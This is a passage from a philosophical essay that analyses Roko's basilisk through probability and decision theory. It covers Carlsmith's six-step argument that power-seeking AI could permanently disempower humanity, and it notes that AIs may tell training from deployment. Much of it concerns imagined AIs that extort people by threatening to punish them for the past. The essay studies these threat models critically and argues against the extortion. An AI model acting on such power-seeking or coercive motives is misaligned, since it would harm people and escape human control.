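Roko gave his AI a motive for torture. That motive makes "A future AI will torture people who didn't help to create it, so that they would have helped" sound like the conclusion of an argument, whereas "A future AI will torture some people" sounds like a film plot. But the longer claim can't be more probable, because it covers only a small part of what the shorter one covers. If it seems more probable to you, the motive is distorting your judgement.

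People are much less likely to judge a subset larger than the group containing it when they estimate counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second a higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men fit each description, and 11% did when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

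You can test a claim about a future AI by imagining 1,000 futures in which a very powerful system exists. First estimate in how many of them it punishes people for things they did before it was built, then in how many of those the offence is failing to help build it, and then in how many of those it spares the people who did help. However rough the estimates are, none can be higher than the one before it, because each counts only some of the futures in the previous group.

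### Multiplying the steps, and what can go wrong

The rule applied to Roko's five premises also applies to any other argument with several premises. If each of six premises has a 0.5 chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If each has a 0.1 chance, the combined chance is one in a million, more than 15,000 times smaller.

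A serious example comes from Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Carlsmith reaches existential catastrophe in six steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still seem worth using.
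4. Some of the systems that people deploy do seek power, with serious effects.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control.
6. The loss of control is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the overall chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. Six equally probable steps would each need a probability of about 68% to give a total of 10%. Setting out the steps lets people who disagree with the total find the step they dispute. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument further, into smaller claims that have their own evidence. One claim that researchers can already test is that some AIs will detect whether they are in training or in use.

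Carlsmith's premises fit the split between existence, wants and treatment quite well until the last part, where they concern the treatment of humanity as a whole. An AI that disempowers everyone also disempowers the people who helped it, so accepting a 10% risk of catastrophe doesn't commit you to any chance that the AI will punish you for not helping. The risk may give you a reason to support work on AI safety, but that is a response to an ordinary forecast.

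Critics of this method object that it pushes estimates too low, and Carlsmith acknowledges much of the problem. People hesitate to call anything 95% likely, so the more premises an argument has, the lower the overall estimate tends to be. Six premises at 90% each give 53%. If each is split into two, the parts should get about 95% each, which keeps the overall estimate about the same. But a cautious person who gives 90% to all twelve will end up with 28%.

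The premises may also depend on one another. Suppose each of six premises seems to have a 50% chance when considered alone. If you multiply those chances as though the premises were independent, you get 1.6%. But a world in which the first four are true may be one where AI is very capable and hard to control, which would make the fifth more likely. If the first has a 50% chance and each of the rest has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the total is 16%, about ten times as high. The correct method is to judge each premise as if all the earlier ones were true, which is difficult when they describe a world you don't expect.

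The conclusion might be true even if a premise is false, since AI could cause a catastrophe in some way that doesn't involve all six premises. Carlsmith therefore treats the estimates from these premises as lower bounds. If three independent routes each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 14%.

One way to check for these errors is to start from how humanity might survive. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. People could ban the research. Powerful AIs could have goals that don't lead them to destroy us. Or people could reliably detect and disable any whose goals would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the others have failed, the risk is one in 16, or about 6%. For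 the risk to be below 1%, each would need a chance of just over 68%.

Cappelen and colleagues think this shifts the burden of proof onto people who dismiss the risk, because they have to say which protection they are relying on. But turning the question round adds no new evidence, and the protections may still not be independent, since a company that is careless about an AI's goals may also be careless about monitoring it. If you get 1% by multiplying the probabilities of the steps to disaster, and 30% by multiplying the probabilities that each protection fails, your estimates are unstable, and any decision should take the whole range into account.

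These objections help Carlsmith's argument more than Roko's. Dependence applies to both. For example, an AI that wants to punish people for the past is more likely to keep records of them. Alternative routes help Carlsmith's argument more, because many different chains of events could end with AI disempowering humanity, and each one adds to his total. Readers of Roko's post have a reason to donate only if the AI ends up punishing people who held back and sparing people who helped, so other AI disasters, however frightening, don't strengthen the case for donating.

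## Comparing the claim with other imagined controllers

Suppose a reader has checked the mechanism and the evidence and still gives Roko's punishment a chance of a few in a billion. To decide what to do, the reader also has to compare Roko's AI with other imagined controllers, meaning hypothetical AIs, gods or simulators that supposedly reward or punish present conduct and for which nobody has independent evidence. These make different demands, and if one that punishes helpers is just as likely as Roko's AI, the two threats cancel. This kind of comparison is the best-known objection to Pascal's wager, and philosophers have argued about it since the 18th century.

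### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, a 17th-century French mathematician, thought that reason could not settle whether God exists. In notes that he never finished, he argued that you should believe anyway, or at least take steps towards believing, because it is the better bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out the bet as a table, in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite values:

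| | God exists | God does not exist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on God | ∞ (salvation) | f₁ |
| Bet against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If p is the probability that God exists, the expected values are:

Bet on God: p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

Bet against God: p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃ = some finite number

Any chance of an infinite prize has infinite expected value, so betting on God is the better choice whether p is one half or one in a trillion. Pascal needs to assume only that the table is right, that p is above zero, and that a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected value.

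Some critics, including Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober in 1994, accepted that the conclusion follows from these assumptions but attacked the assumptions. Hajek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argued that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose you toss a coin and bet on God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss is worth as much as betting on God outright. Going out for a hamburger instead is also worth as much, provided there is some chance that you will end up believing in God anyway. The theory then can't recommend any act over any other.

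Anyone who tries to strengthen Roko's argument by making the punishment infinite runs into the same problem. Helping and refusing both leave some chance of punishment, so both would have an expected value of minus infinity. The argument works better with a punishment that is enormous but finite.

### The many-gods objection

Pascal's table includes only one god. The philosopher Denis Diderot objected in 1746 that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". If reason can't decide, the column for "God does not exist" should be divided among all the other gods who might exist.

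Other controllers are easy to invent. In *Pascal's Wager* (1966), a reply to Pascal, the philosopher James Cargile imagined a different god for every real number, each of whom likes contemplating that number more than doing anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people who bet on him and rewards people who don't. An infinite prize could also come from a machine that gives everyone endless pleasure, whatever they believed.

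Adding more gods doesn't automatically help the non-believer. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, considers a table with one god who saves only Christians and another who saves only Muslims. Both religions then have infinite expected value, and non-belief still doesn't. A god who saves everybody isn't enough to fix this, because Christians would win if either that god or the Christian one existed, and non-believers would have only one way to win. To match the believers, non-believers need a god who saves only sceptics:

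| | Christian-favouring god | Muslim-favouring god | Sceptic-favouring god | No god |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Choose neither | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

Some critics conclude that the wager fails if the sceptics' god has any chance of existing. Duncan thinks that goes too far, and gives the example of two lottery tickets. Someone will draw one marble from an urn of 999,999 black marbles and one white one. The first ticket wins if the marble is black, and the second if it is white. If the prize is infinite, the tickets have the same expected value, but choosing the second would be absurd.

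Duncan therefore replaces ∞ with H, a finite number as large as you like, so that probabilities matter again. Betting on the Christian god is then better than non-belief only if

chance of the Christian-favouring god − chance of the sceptic-favouring god > net worldly cost of believing / H

This rearranges the earlier test for threats, harm × difference in chances > cost. When H is enormous, the right-hand side is almost zero, so the result depends on which god is more likely, even if the margin is tiny.

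Duncan finds some support for both a god who favours Christians and a god who favours sceptics. The New Testament offers testimony for the first, and no scripture describes the second. But if a good god had left people too little evidence, rewarding those who withheld belief would be less unfair than rewarding those who believed anyway. Duncan thinks each god has well under a 1% chance of existing, and that nobody can tell which is more likely. Readers who trust the Gospels more than Duncan does can reasonably disagree, but their disagreement would be about evidence, and Pascal had hoped for an argument that didn't depend on it.

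### Rival AIs

The same objection applies to influence claims. Roko's AI is only one of the controllers that might care, or fail to care, whether you helped to build it:

| Imagined AI | If you help | If you refuse | Gives you a reason to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punishes refusal (Roko's) | Nothing happens | Punishment | Help |
| Punishes help | Punishment | Nothing happens | Refuse |
| Punishes everyone | Punishment | Punishment | Do neither |
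| Rewards refusal | Nothing happens | Reward | Refuse |
| Does not care | Nothing happens | Nothing happens | Do neither |

None of these AIs needs an absurd motive. An AI might punish helpers because they funded a rival project, or because it judges them reckless for building something so powerful. It might reward refusal to discourage extortion, which works only when people give in. An AI that punishes everyone is terrifying, but donating wouldn't protect you from it. The AI that doesn't care is probably the most likely of the five, because nobody has to explain why it would spend resources on the distant past.

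Arguments very like Roko's can also lead to a benevolent controller. Scott Alexander's blog post *The Hour I First Believed*, published on April Fools' Day in 2018, begins with acausal trade between superintelligent AIs in different universes and then adds the "values handshake". Suppose one AI's goal is to make paperclips and another's is to make thumbtacks, and both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by rewriting themselves as a single AI whose goal is a 60–40 mix. If AIs can predict one another across universes, they would all gain by joining such a pact.

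Alexander uses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging to argue that the strongest AIs need not dominate the pact. God tells you that he tossed a coin. If it had landed tails, he would have given you $1,000,000, but only if he predicted that you would give him $5 on heads. It landed heads, and he asks for the $5. Paying now gains you nothing, but people who would pay do better on average over both outcomes. By similar reasoning, a strong AI might treat weak ones generously because it could have been weak itself. The pact would then aim at the greatest total good of everyone willing to join, which utilitarians regard as the moral law.

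Finally, the combined AI could simulate people at the moment they die and give them a pleasant afterlife, on the only condition that they had been good people.

The post is at least partly a joke, and several steps in its argument are doubtful. It assumes that making copies of you divides your consciousness among them, and a commenter objected that creating a replica of you on the Moon would then instantly halve your consciousness on Earth. But if such steps are too speculative to support belief in a kind controller, the case for a cruel one fails too, because it relies on similar steps. If a reader accepts both arguments, the cruel controller wants them to donate out of fear, while the kind one might prefer that they give the money to a hospital.

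### Mere possibility arguments

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed two tests for arguments like these while studying nanotechnology. Around 2005, critics of the technology warned that tiny implants could control people's minds, and enthusiasts promised that tiny machines would clear blocked arteries. Nobody could give a meaningful probability for either. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) calls such reasoning a mere possibility argument, because it draws a practical conclusion only from the fact that something could happen. In its negative form, the argument is that A can lead to B, B would be bad, so we should not do A. In its positive form, B would be good, so we should do A.

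Some of these arguments are sound. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, you should tell him that it might be loaded. You have no evidence that it is, but nothing comparably bad could come of putting the pistol down.

People can construct mere possibility arguments without limit. For example, taking almost any action, or not taking it, could start a quarrel that ends in a war. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody happens to have mentioned, and against choosing those that suit a view you already hold. Both mistakes are easy to make with the basilisk, because Roko's version is the one people have heard of.

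Hansson's later paper, *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), applies the idea to the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Studies have found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has given a plausible mechanism. Scientists can't prove with absolute certainty that the vaccine has never contributed to autism in anyone, but that possibility is no better supported than the possibility that strawberry ice cream causes autism, or that the vaccine protects against it.

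### The two tests applied to the basilisk

Hansson's test of alternative effects looks for an opposite effect of the same action. If one is at least as plausible and matters at least as much, it defeats the original argument. In the basilisk's case, the action is refusing to help:

| Form of the argument | The basilisk |
| --- | --- |
| A can lead to B. | Refusing to help can lead to an AI punishing you. |
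| B is bad. | The punishment would be terrible. |
| So don't do A. | So don't refuse. |
| But if you do A, B′ is no less plausible than B. | But if you refuse, an AI that rewards you for it is no less plausible. |
| Gaining B′ matters at least as much as avoiding B. | The reward would be at least as good as the punishment is bad. |
| So do A. | So refuse. |

The first two lines are true, since almost anything is possible and torment is bad. The fifth is open to dispute, because many people would turn down an even chance of heaven or hell. They think no reward makes up for extreme suffering, so for them an AI that rewards refusal can't cancel out one that tortures refusers, even if the two are equally likely.

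The test of alternative causes avoids this difficulty. It asks whether the bad outcome is just as plausible if you *don't* take the action:

| Form of the argument | The basilisk |
| --- | --- |
| A can lead to B. | Refusing to help can lead to an AI punishing you. |
| B is bad. | The punishment would be terrible. |
| So don't do A. | So don't refuse. |
| But if you don't do A, B′ is no less plausible than B is if you do. | But if you help, punishment by an AI that objects to helpers is no less plausible. |
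| Avoiding B′ matters at least as much as avoiding B. | The two punishments are equally bad. |
| So do A. | So refuse. |

The fifth line now holds automatically, because the punishment is the same on both sides. Only the fourth line remains in dispute. Hansson counts it as true if the rival is at least as plausible, or if nobody can tell which is more plausible.

The final line of both tests is slightly too strong. Hansson adds in a note that if the two possibilities merely balance, they cancel the argument against A without creating one for it. This is enough to defeat the basilisk argument, because helping costs money, and once the threats cancel, you still have your ordinary reasons to spend that money on something else.

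These tests don't defeat every influence claim. When a friend warns the student that AI may take over translation, someone could reply that AI might take over electrical work instead. That is possible, but vacancies fell in translation, so the two outcomes are not equally plausible. Hansson describes the same kind of reply in an argument about smoking. A smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill replies that newspapers say the same about eggs, meat and milk. But scientists have found that smoking kills about half of smokers early, and they have found nothing comparable for eggs.

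In 2011, Hansson made the two tests the third step of a five-step procedure:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Use science to refute some of them or make them more specific.
3. Apply the two symmetry tests.
4. Judge how serious the survivors are, by asking whether the danger is new, whether it has any limits in space and time, and whether it interferes with complex systems.
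5. Imagine looking back from each possible future, and choose an act that you could still defend.

The procedure assesses seriousness at the fourth step because, if seriousness came first, the result would favor whichever threat somebody had described in the most extreme terms. A superintelligent AI that tortures people forever would score very highly on seriousness, since it would be new and its effects would have no limits. An AI that tortures its helpers would also score very highly.

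The fifth step also favours refusing. If you gave away your savings and no vengeful AI ever appeared, or one appeared and punished you for helping, you would find it hard to defend your choice. If you refused and Roko's AI punished you, you would suffer terribly, but you could still say truthfully that nothing you knew in advance favoured that AI over its opposite.

### Are the rivals really as likely?

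People who take the basilisk seriously have good replies, and they all target the fourth line of Hansson's tests.

Companies build AIs to do useful work, and a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly be useless, so the AIs people will build are a tiny and unusual sample of those minds. You therefore can't assume that an AI with one goal is just as likely as an AI with the opposite goal. A badly designed factory system could lead to an AI that makes too many paperclips, but it is hard to see why anyone would build an AI with the goal of keeping the number of paperclips as low as possible.

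This reply is correct, and it defeats any version of the many-gods objection that only lists imaginary AIs. But developers' choices don't clearly favour Roko's AI. Developers want systems that customers will trust, which mostly favours AIs that don't torture anyone. A ruthless company or government might build an AI that rewards its supporters and punishes its opponents, but you would have to have supported that particular organisation, and a competitor's AI might punish you for it.

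A stronger reply is that some demands are more natural than others. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to prefer that it had existed sooner, so very different AIs might all want people to have helped create them. An AI that punishes helpers needs a more unusual motive. Most people would also think of Roko's version first, which makes it easier for different AIs to settle on that demand without communicating.

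The point about motives breaks the symmetry, but only at the step about what the AI wants. An AI wants *itself* to have existed sooner, and money for one project may delay another. More importantly, an AI that only wants help does better by bluffing, so one that really punishes people needs some further motive, such as a taste for revenge. That motive might lead it to punish the people who built it. The basilisk's fame makes little difference, since an AI that bluffs benefits from it as much as one that would carry out its threat. These considerations may slightly favour Roko's version, but nobody knows by how much.

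A third reply from Pascal's defenders is that invented rivals deserve less belief than proposals with independent support. Jeff Jordan dismisses outlandish gods because no tradition supports them. William Lycan and George Schlesinger favor an absolutely perfect God as the simplest kind, just as scientists favor the simplest theory that fits the data. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, contrasts philosophers, who enjoy inventing gods with strange motives, with safety engineers at nuclear power plants, who can't indulge in such inventions.

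Critics find these defences too convenient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* criticizes Pascal's supporters for limiting the wager to "genuine" options without defining the term, and for excusing Pascal as unaware of other cultures when he wasn't. Still, it is reasonable to give more credence to a god whom millions of people say they have experienced than to a god who likes contemplating the number 7.3.

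This defence doesn't work for the basilisk, because it is also an invention. It comes from a 2010 blog post and has no scripture, no witnesses and hardly any tradition. A safety engineer who refused to consider invented threats would discard the basilisk along with its rivals. Being thought of first isn't evidence for the basilisk, just as the detective's naming of Mortimer Snodgrass wasn't evidence against him.

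### When opposed possibilities cancel

If we know nothing about future AIs, the probabilities sometimes cancel, but not always. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) offers a way to tell when they do.

Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. You both arrive everywhere a little later that day and delay other people by a few seconds. That is enough to change which children some of them conceive, and one of those children's descendants may become a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. These effects are real and don't fade with time. They are also unlikely to actually cancel out, because the sum of many independent effects, each as likely to be good as bad, tends to grow in size with the square root of their number.

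But they do cancel in your expectations. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an exactly matching story in which *not* helping her does, and you have no more reason to believe one than the other. Greaves calls cases with this evidential symmetry "simple cluelessness", and argues that you should give the matching stories equal probability and base your decision on the effects you can foresee.

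Her argument relies on some version of the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, you might give "red" and "not red" a probability of one half each. But if you count ten possible colours instead, red gets one tenth. Greaves accepts that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies, but she thinks it clearly applies when two stories match as closely as those about the old lady.

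She calls it complex cluelessness when you have some reason to think that one act has better long-term effects, some reason to think that the other does, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also affects population size, and people make serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so you can't just assign each side 50%.

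*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If so, even the simple cases need more care. But the distinction still helps us spot when someone has assumed a symmetry without checking.

An AI that punishes cat owners and an AI that punishes people without cats are close to a simple case. Nobody has a reason to expect either, so the two possibilities cancel out. The basilisk and its opposite are more like a complex case. The argument for Roko's AI is that it would want to exist sooner, while an AI that punishes helpers might be angry about their recklessness or their support for its rivals. Nobody has a scale for comparing such different kinds of reason, so we shouldn't claim that the two chances are exactly equal or assume that Roko's must be higher because it came with an argument.

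### A calculation with two rival AIs

Suppose you assign a 3 in a billion chance to an AI that punishes refusal and a 2 in a billion chance to one that punishes help, and your own help is too small to change either chance. Either punishment would be as bad as losing 10¹² units of value, and helping would lose you 10,000 units.

If you refuse, your expected loss from punishment is 3/10⁹ × 10¹² = 3,000. If you help, it is 2/10⁹ × 10¹² = 2,000. Helping therefore avoids 1,000 units of expected harm. Now suppose you think a little more about AIs that might resent their creators, and raise the second estimate from 2 to 4 in a billion:

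| | Second AI at 2 in a billion | Second AI at 4 in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected punishment if you refuse | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Expected punishment if you help | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Harm avoided by helping | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| After the 10,000 cost of helping | −9,000 | −11,000 |

Together, the two AIs' threats give you a reason to help under the smaller estimate but a reason to refuse under the larger one. Refusing is the better choice in both cases, because the loss from helping is much larger than either balance of the threats. By Duncan's rule, helping would be worthwhile only if the difference between the two chances exceeded 10,000/10¹², or 10 in a billion.

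Assuming a greater harm makes the possible gain or loss from helping larger, but doesn't help you find out which answer is right. A supporter of the basilisk could argue that 10¹² is too small for the worst torture imaginable. If the harm is 10¹⁴, helping has a net gain of 90,000 units with the smaller estimate and a net loss of 110,000 with the larger one, so the decision still depends on which estimate you use.

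Nobody can estimate the two AIs' chances precisely enough to know which is larger. The chances differ by one in a billion, and being tired or rested could change either estimate by more than that. People's reasoning about numbers goes wrong at about this scale, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post on Pascal's wager.

You can represent this sort of ignorance by keeping several sets of probabilities at once. Greaves considers three rules for choosing among acts when the sets disagree, and the two estimates above show how the rules differ when the harm is 10¹⁴. The most permissive rule allows any act unless another is better on every set, so you may either help or refuse. The strictest rule allows an act only if no other is better on any set, which rules out both helping and refusing, even though you must do one or the other. Under the third, there is no definite answer about whether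 either act is permissible. None of the rules requires you to help. With the original harm of 10¹², refusing is better on both sets, so all three rules allow it.

A supporter of the basilisk might insist that one side must still have a small advantage, since two guesses are almost never exactly equal. Whether a difference of one in a billion should change what anyone does is part of the general question of how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes.

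### What would break the tie

Independent evidence that a controller like Roko's AI is coming would give it an advantage over its rivals. For example, a leaked design document might show that a company plans to train its AI to punish people who opposed the project. The evidence has to favour this controller in particular. Faster progress in AI wouldn't count, because it makes every AI in the table more likely, including the ones that punish helpers.

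The claim would also be stronger if some mechanism selected this demand over others. An AI's general wish to have existed sooner doesn't do this, but a public, enforceable commitment by its developers to carry out the punishment would. The threat would then come from identifiable people before the AI existed, and governments could deal with it as they deal with other threats.

An experiment could also help distinguish the claim from its rivals. Researchers could have AI models play a game in which some people had a chance to help create the model's character before play began. During the game, the model can pay a small sum to punish any of these people, and there are no later rounds in which a reputation for punishing would be useful. If advanced AIs tend to become basilisks, more capable models should be more willing to pay to punish those who refused to help, and should spare those who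 helped. If advanced AIs tend to resent their creators, more capable models should be more willing to pay to punish those who helped, and should spare those who refused. If they don't care about the past, they should keep their money.

Suppose the models did punish refusers, and that this result was four times as probable if Roko's AI is the likelier kind than if its opposite is. Odds of 3 to 2 in favour of Roko's AI would then become 12 to 2, or 6 to 1. A ratio of four may be too high, because a small game would provide only weak evidence about a superintelligent AI. But the result would be the first observation to favour one of these imagined AIs over the other.

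## Handling tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes

Suppose a reader decides that Roko's AI is more likely than an AI that punishes helpers, but only by one in 10³⁰. Nobody could defend an estimate that small. Yet if the punishment is as bad as losing 10⁴⁰ units of value, helping avoids an expected loss of 10¹⁰ units, a million times the value given up by helping in the earlier example. As long as the difference in probability isn't exactly zero, somebody can always name a harm large enough to decide whether to help.

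Philosophers usually discuss this problem through Pascal's mugging, a case in which a tiny probability of a vast but finite payoff seems to oblige someone to meet an absurd demand.

### Two muggings

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you hand over five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers (3 to the 3 to the 3, and so on) containing 7.6 trillion 3s. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

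The story's improbability may not offset the harm the stranger threatens, because the harm can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Under the universal prior, each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its probability, so a story that takes more than 332 bits starts with a probability below one in 10¹⁰⁰, which is small enough to offset a threat to 10¹⁰⁰ people. But the stranger can raise the threat to 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ people by adding a few words, and the story would have to be more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits long to offset that. Yudkowsky feared that an AI that calculated this way would base all its decisions on whatever minute differences remained between such stories.

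The reply that opposite threats cancel is weaker against the stranger's threat than against the basilisk. One commenter asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that the stranger said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance. That slight tendency is enough for the argument to work. Roko's readers lack even this evidence, because no AI has told them anything.

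Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring back more tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that he will keep his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal sensibly answers that he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much harder to believe than a promise of 100. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. If the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, his expected gain is

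10¹⁸ × 1/10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 days.

Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal arguably went wrong by naming a probability before hearing the promise. After that, the mugger only had to promise more than 10¹⁶ days. Pascal's earlier answer, that larger promises are less believable, would have protected him if he had kept to it and at least halved the probability each time the mugger doubled the reward.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a firm policy of ignoring blackmail would also deal with Yudkowsky's stranger, but that policy would not work against Bostrom's mugger, who threatens nobody.

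### Limiting how much an outcome can matter

One response is to cap how good an outcome can be, which economists call bounded utility. Suppose no reward can be worth more to Pascal than a billion ordinary happy days. The mugger's offer is then worth at most 10⁹/10¹⁶, or one ten-millionth of a day, and Pascal keeps his wallet however many days the mugger promises.

The limit causes trouble elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, consider someone for whom 10 billion years of happy life is already very close to the limit. This person can choose between two bets on a fair coin:

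| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First bet | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Second bet | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The extra 70 zeros add almost nothing to the value of heads, so the person takes the first bet to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

If there is a limit on the total value of the world, and wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world may already be near that limit. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would then add almost no value. Most people would say that what happened in those galaxies is irrelevant to how much helping these people matters.

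To rebut the basilisk argument, you would need a limit on how bad things can get, which is harder to believe in. The billionth year of torment doesn't seem less bad than the first. And if 10 billion years of torment were already close to the limit, you would have to prefer a 50% chance of 10⁸⁰ years to a 51% chance of 10 billion years.

### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defended a version of this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing in part that you only live once. Maximising expected value works well if you face the same bet often enough for wins and losses to average out, but a human life is too short for that. If Pascal accepted a new offer like the mugger's every second for 80 years, he would still have about one chance in four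 million of ever being paid.

One reason to ignore tiny probabilities is that a single person's long shots may never average out. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts that this looks like a good reason when the decision concerns your own life. It is less convincing in moral decisions, because how well the world goes depends on countless people's choices, and their long shots can average out even if yours don't. A reader who is afraid of being tortured is making a decision about their own life.

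Monton's view has a serious technical problem because you can divide any risk into smaller ones. Suppose you ignore everything less likely than one in a million, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that your house will burn down this year. The fire could start in 10,000 different ways, depending on the room, the cause and the time, and each might have a chance of one in 10 million. You would then ignore every way the fire could start, and so ignore the entire one in 1,000 risk.

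Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix in which you rank all the outcomes from worst to best, instead of judging each one separately, and ignore only the extreme ends of the ranking, where the combined probability is below the threshold. All the fires then count together. But this creates a sudden drop at the threshold. Saving one life with a probability just above it would be at least as good as saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it, even if the probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent.

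Any particular threshold is also hard to justify. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to derive one from an assumption implicit in expected utility theory, but acknowledges that the result is still somewhat arbitrary. Adopting a threshold may also change less than people hope. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* argues that the case for giving priority to the far future can hold even if we ignore tiny probabilities.

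### Doubting stories that give you enormous power

Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's post by suggesting that the stranger's story is improbable because it makes you solely responsible for the fate of so many people. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, very few of them can ever have that responsibility for all the others. So before you look at any evidence, your probability of having such power over N people should be no more than about 1 in N.

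Yudkowsky named this the leverage penalty. It makes the size of the threat irrelevant, because N lives multiplied by a chance of 1 in N is always one life. A further penalty for the complexity of the story brings the expected number of lives well below one. The stranger can then make giving him five dollars more valuable only by showing you evidence. If that evidence is a thousand times more likely if his story is true than if it is false, paying him becomes about a thousand times more valuable, whether he has threatened a million people or 3↑↑↑↑3.

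Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) shows a problem with treating a claim as less likely the more people it says you could affect. Suppose a stranger tears a hole in the sky and offers to save 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ people. Under this rule you still have to refuse, because no experience could provide enough evidence that the offer is real. It would always be more likely that your neurons had rearranged themselves at random and produced a hallucination. Then a colleague shows you simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. You have to reject those too, because if they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to support that many people, and everyone alive today would have too much influence over whether those descendants ever exist.

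The penalty causes less trouble for ordinary large numbers. Yudkowsky estimates that it gives people on Earth a prior chance of about one in 10⁶⁸ of being responsible for the whole future of the reachable universe. 226 bits of evidence can overcome a prior that low, and human eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. Yudkowsky found the reasoning behind the penalty unsatisfactory but couldn't think of anything better.

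A blunter approach is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends this as the most promising way to justify keeping your wallet, but concedes that it won't rule out every long shot. Such confidence doesn't help against the mugger in Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), who asks for a pint of beer and claims no magical powers. This mugger relies on plausible claims about the long-term future and the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday act will affect it.

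Hanson's penalty also does little against the basilisk in its usual form. Roko's AI threatens to torment one person, you, and it isn't surprising that your choices affect what happens to you.

### Shrinking weak estimates

Another response is to move a rough estimate most of the way back towards what you would have expected without it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He had often met people who multiplied several guesses together and treated the answer as the value of a donation.

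BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, did this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scored 3.78, and one with a hundred scored 4.88. The more real reviews a beer had, the less the imaginary ones affected its score.

For acts, Karnofsky used a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, both for the prior and for the error in the estimate. Suppose experience tells you that the values of the acts open to you average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a particular act is worth X, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of E. Bayes' rule gives an adjusted value of

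X / (1 + E²).

A mugger's estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be zero or twice as large, so E is about as big as X:

| Estimate (X) | Error (E) | Adjusted value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

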